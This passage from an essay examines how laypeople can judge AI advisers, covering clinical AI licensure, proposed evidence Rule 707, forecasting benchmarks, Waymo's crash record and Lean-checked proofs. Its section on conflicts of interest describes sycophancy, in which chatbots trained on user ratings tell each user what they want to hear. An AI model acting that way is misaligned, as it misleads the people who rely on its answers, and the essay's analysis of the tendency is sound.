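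American doctors have to pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination and work under supervision as residents. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, 2025). Device clearance works fairly well for a program that only reads chest scans, but not for a language model that can discuss any symptom. Bressman has argued for treating such models more like clinicians, who need a licence and supervision.

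Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set out a detailed version of this idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which the medical journal JAMA published in April 2026. It concerns systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman described the steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania:

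1. The system scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the licensing examination and on any relevant specialist exams.
2. It works in a clinic for a supervised period, similar to a residency, while human clinicians review its cases.
3. It receives a licence for a limited range of tasks in that setting. It might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe drugs without a clinician.
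4. The licence lasts one or two years, and monitoring continues throughout.

A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would run the scheme, but Congress has not created it. Utah already allows AI to prescribe some drugs, and ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislators, would have states license autonomous clinical AI as a new class of healthcare provider. Bergman would prefer states to concentrate on matters such as supervision and enforcement rather than certify clinical competence themselves.

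The exam is the least convincing part of the proposal. When a person passes a hard medical exam, we can reasonably assume she can also do many easier things that the exam left out. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, note that models can do impressively well at some tasks yet fail unexpectedly at similar ones. An AI system's score is therefore weaker evidence of what it can do outside the exam. The supervised period would help, since clinicians would see how the system handles real patients. Bergman also wants hospitals to test systems on their own patients, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning that a vendor's good results may not hold up elsewhere. These tests would probably be more useful to patients than the exam score. The scheme would also need a rule for updates, because a developer could change a system substantially between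 renewals.

Outside medicine, people often rely on AI systems that have no credentials. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses students who ask AI whether they have understood a topic. A student who disputes a teacher's assessment can ask another teacher or appeal, but has no comparable procedure for correcting a chatbot.

### How courts screen experts and machines

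Jurors often have to choose between experts whose reasoning they can't assess. In US federal courts, the judge first decides whether the jury should hear an expert at all. Under a test dating from 1923, judges asked whether the expert's method was generally accepted in its field, and so relied on agreement among experts. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced this test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* with a broader set of criteria, which still included general acceptance, along with peer review. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case.

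Like patients, judges are rarely experts in the relevant science, so they have to evaluate much of the evidence indirectly. But unlike a patient, who has to rely on what her advisers choose to tell her, a judge can hear arguments from both sides before the trial and exclude an expert whose methods nobody has adequately tested.

Rule 702 was written for witnesses, and it may not apply when a party offers a machine's output without one. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The person presenting the report might be a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer. In 2025 the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would require machine output to meet the four conditions of Rule 702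 if the same output would count as expert testimony from a person.

In response to public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the proposal in a May 2026 report. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. According to the accompanying note, if nobody can explain a system's results, courts should usually find that it has not been shown to be reliable. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by establishing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The committee was thus prepared to accept good evidence about a system in place of an explanation of how it reached a particular answer. It remained concerned that lawyers cannot cross-examine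 a machine, and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that an output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

Critics of the original proposal said that it could cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage, and that hiring technical experts would favour wealthy litigants. Others thought it premature, though the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already facing the problem. In May, the committee decided to hear from specialists before putting the revised rule out for comment. When it heard from them in October, panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the output of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by November officials were "inching toward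 mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. Even if they revive Rule 707, the earliest it could take effect is more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

### Who gains from the answer

Non-experts can often find out about an expert's interests even when they can't assess the expert's work. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap gives a reader with no knowledge of oncology some reason to be more careful with company-sponsored research. It doesn't prove that money distorted the conclusions, because companies may have sponsored research on more promising drugs. The patient can likewise ask whether her specialist earns more by operating.

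The interests of the people who build and buy an AI system can bias its conclusions, even though the system itself earns nothing. A company that mainly fears lawsuits over missed tumours might set its system to report a tumour on the slightest evidence. A hospital that wants to save money on follow-up tests might prefer a less sensitive setting. If many hospitals use the same system, their agreement would not reveal the bias. Goldman noticed the same problem with human experts when a whole field shares a bias.

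With a chatbot, the interests of the person asking matter too. After a fatal explosion at a Houston factory in 2020, the manufacturer 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness in the resulting lawsuit. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that he used ChatGPT extensively to prepare his report and asked it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury returned a verdict of $61.5 million and assigned 3M 30% of the fault. It is hard to know how much the chat history influenced the jurors, but they could see what was wrong with that request without knowing any engineering. In another case, a federal magistrate judge ordered the disclosure of an expert's AI prompts, though the order is on hold. If courts regularly demand such records, experts who use AI may find it harder to hide their bias than experts who don't.

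Training can also bias a chatbot towards the views of whoever is using it. Developers commonly train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the training encourages the chatbot to agree with its users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Unlike an ordinary conflict of interest, this bias changes with the user. An expert paid by a drug company favours its drug whoever is listening, but a sycophantic chatbot might tell a worried patient that a scan shows a problem and a hopeful patient that the same scan is clear.

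In Goldman's terms, a chatbot that is just as likely to agree with the patient when she is wrong as when she is right is a non-discriminating reflector of her, and its agreement should not make her more confident. Suppose instead that the chatbot agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right and 80% when she is wrong. If she thinks the shadow is a scar but gives herself only even odds of being right, the chatbot's agreement raises the probability that she is right to just 54%, while its disagreement lowers it to 20%. So when a chatbot usually agrees with her, its disagreement should change her confidence more than its agreement does.

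She can partly protect herself by leaving her own opinion out of the question, or by asking again in a new conversation and suggesting the opposite. If the answer changes to match, she has good reason to ignore it, and she can see this without knowing any radiology. A consistent answer may still be wrong, even if it sounds confident. Karnatak and colleagues cite research showing that users may treat fluent, confident writing as a sign of credibility even when it is inaccurate. They want systems to keep stating their limits when users press for confirmation. If the hospital's system receives only the scan, it can't adjust its answer to fit her opinion.

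### Whether novices can use these signs

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that agreement, credentials and the rest are appropriate signs of expertise. But he denies that novices can use them to decide whom to trust, because applying them properly takes expertise.

Climate change is one of his main examples. A novice may know that most climate scientists agree, but contrarians reply that the scientists are guilty of groupthink. To answer this, she would need to know how much climate scientists should rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy in any science, as when a biologist accepts evolutionary theory without testing it herself, and the right amount varies by field. Credentials may not settle the dispute either, since the contrarians' allies included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. If the novice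 points out that some contrarians have financial interests, they will say that scientists depend on grants.

Levy compares novices who try to settle such questions to experts who judge fields outside their own, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing. If an epidemiologist's opinions about economics are unreliable, a layperson's are unlikely to be better. He adds that people on both sides of these disputes already use Goldman's signs, but give weight to credentials from institutions they trust. People can therefore use the signs to extend their trust to new sources, but they will choose well only if they trusted the right sources to begin with. Disputes also tend to end when the signs clearly favour one side, so the signs are least useful in the disputes that persist.

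This argument is persuasive about long public disputes in which one side works hard to look like the experts. The patient's situation is different, because probably nobody has set up a false medical board to certify her specialist, and Levy grants that the signs filter out some unreliable sources. AI companies have plenty of money and a strong motive to produce impressive credentials for their systems. But Levy considers it especially hard for outsiders to judge whether sources are independent, and this is easier to investigate for AI models, because researchers can give two models the same questions and count their shared mistakes. The patient would still have to trust the researchers, but their rivals can repeat the count, while an accusation of groupthink is harder to check.

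In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about "cognitive islands", fields in which outsiders have no independent test of expertise. People who know nothing about engineering can see whether a bridge stays up, but in ethics or art it may take good judgement to recognise good judgement in someone else. People who start with poor moral judgement may choose advisers with similar faults, learn from them, and then choose even worse advisers, even while sincerely trying to improve. Chatbots could make this worse if developers train them on the ratings of people who have the same faults.

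A biopsy can show whether the shadow on the patient's scan was a tumour, so reading scans is not a field of this kind. But she might also ask a chatbot whether a few more years of life would be worth the risks and pain of surgery, and no similar test can show whether its advice was good.

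## What a track record can show

The patient would get her own biopsy result only after deciding what to do, but a hospital that collects such results can compile a track record, which compares a source's past answers with what turned out to be true. She does not need to know radiology, or how either source reached its answers, to see that a source that was right about 95 shadows out of 100 did better than one that was right about 90. A track record is therefore especially useful for judging an opaque source, provided that it includes enough cases and that they resemble hers.

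### Believing a reliable source without understanding it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an AI system's result if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one whose results are right most of the time. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation programs can replace this kind of justification, because such a program is another algorithm, and its users need some reason to think that it describes the first one correctly.

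Developers can gather evidence that a system is reliable by checking its answers against known solutions and experimental data, and by testing whether its results depend on an arbitrary feature of the model. They can also consider how well similar methods have worked before, and ask experts to assess the system. Durán (2025) adds in *Beyond transparency* that reliability is a tendency to get things right across a suitable range of cases, not merely a good track record. For example, a system tested only on 20 easy scans could get them all right without being reliable.

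Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. On about 1,850 ID photographs, it scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When its makers shuffled the labels and retrained it, it did no better than chance, so it had probably detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this result gives nobody a reason to believe that a stranger is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network has no information about, and developers can achieve high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. This seems right, but it is not a reason to give up on track records. This network's record was a poor guide to strangers until someone had checked whether it did as well on larger and more varied data, a question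 Durán also raises.

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors gave people aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone worked out what it does in the body, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons removed much more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Some writers conclude that it would be a "lethal prejudice" to prefer an AI system that people can understand to a more accurate one that they can't. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends this preference.

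The comparison with medicines is a good reply to the view that doctors should never act on an unexplained result. But aspirin stays the same from year to year, whereas a developer can replace an AI model overnight. Drug trials also usually measure whether patients get better, while a test of a diagnostic system may measure only whether its answers were right. Durán and Jongsma accept that a correct answer may not settle what to do. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, one doctor might give antibiotics immediately and another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both could say they were putting safety first.

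### Pigeons that recognise breast cancer

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues showed pigeons images of breast tissue and gave them food for pecking one button if the tissue was benign and another if it was malignant. In 15 days the birds went from guessing to being right 85% of the time. They did about as well on images they had never seen, so they had not just memorised the answers. When the researchers combined the votes of four birds, the group scored 0.99 on the scale in Durán's example, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for the individual birds.

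Alvarado (2022), in *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?*, uses pigeons to argue against replacing radiologists with AI. Defenders of replacement say that neural networks are more accurate and cheaper than radiologists. Alvarado replies that we would not have enough reason to trust a pigeon in a radiologist's place even if it were more accurate and cheaper, so these advantages don't give us enough reason to trust AI in that role either.

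Part of the appeal of this argument may come from how little the real pigeons had proved. A pathologist had picked fairly straightforward images, half of them malignant. If only 1 in 100 had been malignant, a bird that was right about 85% of each kind would have been wrong in about 95% of the cases it called cancer. Heavy compression of the image files reduced the birds' accuracy from 94% to 73% until they had further training. They also failed to learn how to classify suspicious masses on mammograms. After weeks of practice they had memorised many of the training images, but on new ones they did no better than guessing. (The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, an article about Alvarado's work, begins with the claim that pigeons can quickly learn to detect cancerous masses on X-rays, which is the task they failed.)

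A hospital could therefore reject the pigeons because of their record, without requiring an explanation of their judgments. Suppose instead that a flock had read 100,000 new scans under ordinary hospital conditions, and had missed half as many cancers as the radiologists with no more false alarms. Refusing to consult the flock would then lead to avoidable deaths, even though consulting it would feel absurd. The hospital might have other reasons to keep its radiologists, but those would not be reasons to doubt the flock's readings.

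Alvarado also argues that nobody has shown that deep neural networks are reliable, and that there are fundamental obstacles to doing so. This objection is weaker than it was in 2022, now that many studies have compared AI with physicians and randomised trials have tested it in breast screening. Whether a particular system is reliable enough depends on its own results.

### How many cases it takes

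Suppose the hospital's system has read 300 scans without an error. If its error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any error-free record, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit at this confidence level.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
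|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Telling two good sources apart takes many more cases. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 88%, and each reads different scans, researchers need about 3,800 scans for each source to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. They need fewer if both sources read the same scans and tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where the weaker source makes all the stronger one's mistakes and a few more, about 400 scans would be enough. A typical patient who has heard about a few dozen of her specialist's cases cannot reliably detect a difference this small.

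Published comparisons can also be too small to show which system is better. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven language models' predictions for 104 football matches. None of the 21 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, although a ranking would still have put one model first.

An average can also hide poor performance on the cases that matter most to a particular patient. Suppose 95% of scans show common conditions and 5% show rare ones. A system that reads 96% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones correctly has an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 40%, or 93.2%. A specialist who is right about 92% of common cases and 90% of rare ones scores 91.9%, so the system looks better, although a patient with a rare condition should much prefer the specialist. And if the system moves to a hospital where 30%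 of cases are rare, its accuracy falls to 79.2% even though the system hasn't changed.

Counting mistakes also leaves out how bad they are. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system that is right in 990. They deny that the system's verdict must be better justified, because AI systems sometimes make mistakes that no person would. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys in which a man called Roger is nearly always right about which pictures show cubes but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Like Hill, they think people know less about what mistakes to expect from machines than from one another.

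This is a good reason to look at a system's mistakes as well as count them. But with 10 mistakes against the oncologist's 50, the system's mistakes would have to be more than five times as harmful on average for the oncologist to be safer. They could be that harmful without anyone noticing, since a disastrous mistake that happens once in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think the problem arises mainly when there are many possible answers, as when a system has to choose among hundreds of neurological diseases. It is less clear how a system could be bizarrely wrong about whether a shadow is a tumour or a scar.

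### What can spoil a record

A track record is most useful when new cases resemble the old ones, and it may be hard to tell whether they do. The University of Oregon article mentions a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. Its record would have stayed good as long as the wolves were photographed in snow. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, but Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its answers matched, or nearly matched, those of local doctors. Some of these disagreements may reflect differences in medical practice rather than mistakes, but foreign hospitals clearly could not have predicted them from the American record.

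The system may also have changed since the test. A hospital can run the new version on its old scans, which is easier than retesting a radiologist who may remember them. But the result is weak evidence if the developer trained the system on those scans. A similar problem affects tests in which AI systems "predict" events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that AI matched the best human forecasters in such tests, because information about the outcomes can leak into the tests.

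Companies can make a record look better by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a system on 300 scans each, and every version would be right 88% of the time in the long run. Luck alone would typically lift the best score to 91% or 92%. News stories select results in a similar way. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a developer of a forecasting AI turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. Readers are unlikely to hear about the traders who took similar risks and lost their money.

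A subtler problem is that AI systems are often scored against experts' own judgments. If the experts are wrong about 10 scans in 100, a perfect system will score 90%, and a system that copies all their mistakes will score 100%. Lebovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied managers at a large US hospital who were evaluating five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in practice. The labels recorded the experts' conclusions but left out their uncertainty and much of what experts do to deal with it.

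Biopsies provide a better check on a system's accuracy, but doctors mostly order them for shadows that look suspicious. If both the system and the specialist dismiss a tumour as a scar, they may be counted as right until the patient becomes ill. To find out how many cancers a system misses, a hospital therefore has to follow up the patients the system classified as healthy.

### Forecasting

Questions about the future avoid some of these problems, because nobody can see the answers in advance and anyone can look them up later. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) defines as the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on two days, and it rains only on the first. The squared errors are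 (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the Brier score is their average, 0.34. Lower scores are better, and someone who said 50% both times would have scored 0.25.

The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who thinks that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain. But a low score may reflect easy questions. If only one event in ten happens, a forecaster who knows nothing else can say 10% every time and score 0.09. Scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the forecasters answered the same questions or the scorer adjusts for difficulty.

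AI systems have improved quickly by this measure. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists early results from ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096, and the general public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.122, and only when it could see a human crowd's forecast. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027.

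The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters. The Hindustan Times reported that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth place. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November, describes specialised AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on standard questions. Someone who relied on the record from a year earlier would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether to consult an AI or a human forecaster.

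Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems' forecasts with ones that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the objection is reasonable, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. The institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the leading AI systems. This alone would not show that they were equally good, since a small enough test would fail to find a difference between almost any two forecasters.

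Another objection is that, on some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, which they can copy. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had beaten that price after correcting for the number of tests. A forecaster who copied the price would have done at least as well as nearly all of them, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement. It may still be a good reason to believe the forecast, as with Max and his mathematician friend, as long as there is a price to copy.

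The record may also not extend to other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The patient's question is also conditional, because she wants to know what will happen if she has the operation and if she doesn't.

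### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has a record that is even easier to understand. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo compiled these figures itself. US regulators require it to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the count, but the company supplies the mileage and decides which human drivers are comparable. That choice is difficult because crash rates differ between cities and types of road, and the police never hear about many minor crashes. Still, Waymo's cars had about 18 injury crashes for every 100 it expected of human drivers, so the result would reverse only if it had overestimated the human rate more than fivefold.

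The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. Somewhat more than one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, which would mean about three deaths over the 270 million miles that Waymo analysed. Even if Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash, the statistical rule of three (dividing three by the miles driven) would give a highest plausible rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the human rate. A passenger can reasonably conclude that Waymo's cars are less likely than human drivers to injure someone on the kinds of road where the cars have mostly driven. The record is weaker evidence about driving in snow or about newly installed software.

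### Learning whom to trust

So far the patient has chosen between advisers with finished records, but people can also adjust their trust in each adviser as results come in. Huang's *Track Records* describes two such proposals. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz recommends imitating the adviser who has done best so far, or a weighted combination of the best ones. Herrmann proposes that politicians weight experts by their past success, using a machine learning technique called prediction with expert advice.

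In one standard version of this technique, a novice starts by giving ten advisers equal weight and uses the weighted average of their forecasts. After each outcome, she multiplies each adviser's weight by *e*^(−*L*/2), where *L* is the squared error of that adviser's forecast, so advisers who keep making large errors soon have almost no influence. Her total squared error provably exceeds the best adviser's by at most 2 ln 10, or about 4.6, however many forecasts she makes. Over 1,000 forecasts, her Brier score is at most 0.005 worse than the best adviser's, even though she did not know at the start who that would be.

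This guarantee holds even if she understands nothing the advisers say and the future doesn't resemble the past. But over ten forecasts it allows her score to be 0.46 worse than the best adviser's, which makes it almost useless for a decision she will face only once. It also ensures only that she will do nearly as well as the best adviser, who may still be a poor forecaster.

Huang's own results are more discouraging. In her computer simulation, scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates her opinion, with some random error. Most then also move towards the average opinion of the colleagues who have predicted the tosses best so far. All the scientists can see each other's complete and accurate records, yet their community ends up with less accurate beliefs than one whose members ignore each other's opinions.

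Some scientists do well in the first few rounds by luck. Others copy them, and soon nearly everyone holds similar opinions, which makes it hard to tell from later results who is better. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who predicts 72% can expect a Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who predicts 70%. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. It improved less when half of them chose their advisers at random.

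Huang contrasts this with a model by Bruner and Holman in which people learn more slowly whom to consult. In that model, the most reliable members end up informing the others. The simulations don't show how often real communities go wrong in this way, and the scientists in Huang's model gather evidence themselves, unlike the patient. But if all radiologists began to consult whichever AI system had the best early results, their readings would become more alike, and it would take many more scans to discover that a different system, or a radiologist working alone, was better.

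## Conclusions that can be checked without following the reasoning

The patient can learn from a track record how often an adviser is right, but not whether a particular answer is right. She could test some answers herself without knowing anything about their source. If somebody tells her that 8,051 is 83 times 97, for example, she can check this in a minute by multiplying. Finding those factors by trying the prime numbers in order would have taken her 23 divisions. The check is the same however the factors were found.

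If somebody tells her instead that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, she has nothing to multiply. She could divide it by all 24 primes up to 89, but that means doing the whole search herself. A claim that something exists is often easy to check once somebody produces an example, but a claim that something never happens usually needs a proof. In 2026, mathematicians working with AI settled famous questions of both kinds.

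### A counterexample that anyone can test

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The rates at which the outputs change with the inputs determine a number called the Jacobian determinant. Where it isn't zero, the map is reversible nearby, because inputs close to each other give different outputs. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so no two inputs share an output.

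In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A sceptic has two things to check. One is that different inputs share an output, which takes only school arithmetic. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0.

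The other claim to check is that the determinant never changes, which takes some calculus. One computes nine derivatives and combines them, and every term containing *x*, *y* or *z* cancels, leaving −2. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code to verify the example.

Finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that more than a thousand coefficients had to vanish at once, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation of why the example works, but nobody needed it to know that the conjecture was false. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs,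 and extends it to lists of any length above three. It does not cover lists of two numbers, for which the conjecture is still open.

### How a computer checks a proof

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which takes one complex number (a number with a "real" and an "imaginary" part) and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. No list of zeros, however long, could prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many to check.

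Experts normally check a new proof by reading it for mistakes, but this works badly when the proof is very long. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that spheres cannot be stacked more densely than grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were "99%" sure of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, which took until 2014.

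The language that most mathematicians now use for this is Lean, and a proof in Lean goes through three stages:

1. Somebody writes the claim in Lean's formal language, in which every symbol has an exact definition.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, usually with many shortcuts, and a large program expands it into elementary steps.
3. A much smaller program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. A single bad step is enough for it to reject the proof.

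For example, if the earlier steps include "every multiple of 6 is even" and "8,052 is a multiple of 6", the rules allow "8,052 is even" as the next step. All the steps are about this simple, so a small program can check them.

The AI may have reached its proof by guesswork, and the large program may contain bugs, but the kernel should reject a faulty proof. People therefore need to understand only the claim. When Anthropic had Claude translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in August 2026, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

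### Who checked the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Alpöge could not vouch for all of it from his own understanding. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

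Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any proof that someone says Lean has checked. The day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to the first three and ruled out the problem raised by the fourth. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

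| Buzzard's question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched. |
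| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof. |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records checks made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the day of the release. One independent kernel took 28 minutes to check the whole proof, and another took less than four. Finding the proof had taken months of expert-guided work with Claude, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

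Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the kernels produced the results, so the checks did not rely on Claude's assessment of its own work. Both mathematicians also published what others need to repeat the checks, which anyone with a powerful enough computer (Sutherland suggests about 100 gigabytes of memory) can do without Claude.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, also made with Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day and again found no errors. A kernel checks the millionth line as reliably as the first, so the shorter proof is not much more certain than the long one. It mainly helps people who want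 to understand the argument.

Someone who has read none of this code can reasonably conclude that the Riemann hypothesis is true. She can also accept the many results that mathematicians had proved by assuming a more general version, as long as those results need it only for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which this proof covers. She should be more careful with explanations of the proof. The kernels checked only the Lean code, so their checks are no reason to believe an English summary of it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

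On the same day as Alpöge's release, another mathematician released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Masullo considers it far from ready. Although a human wrote the draft for other humans to read, a non-expert can conclude almost nothing from it, and much less than from the 17 million lines that nobody has read.

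### What people still have to trust

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but it holds only if the formal statement means the same thing as the English one.

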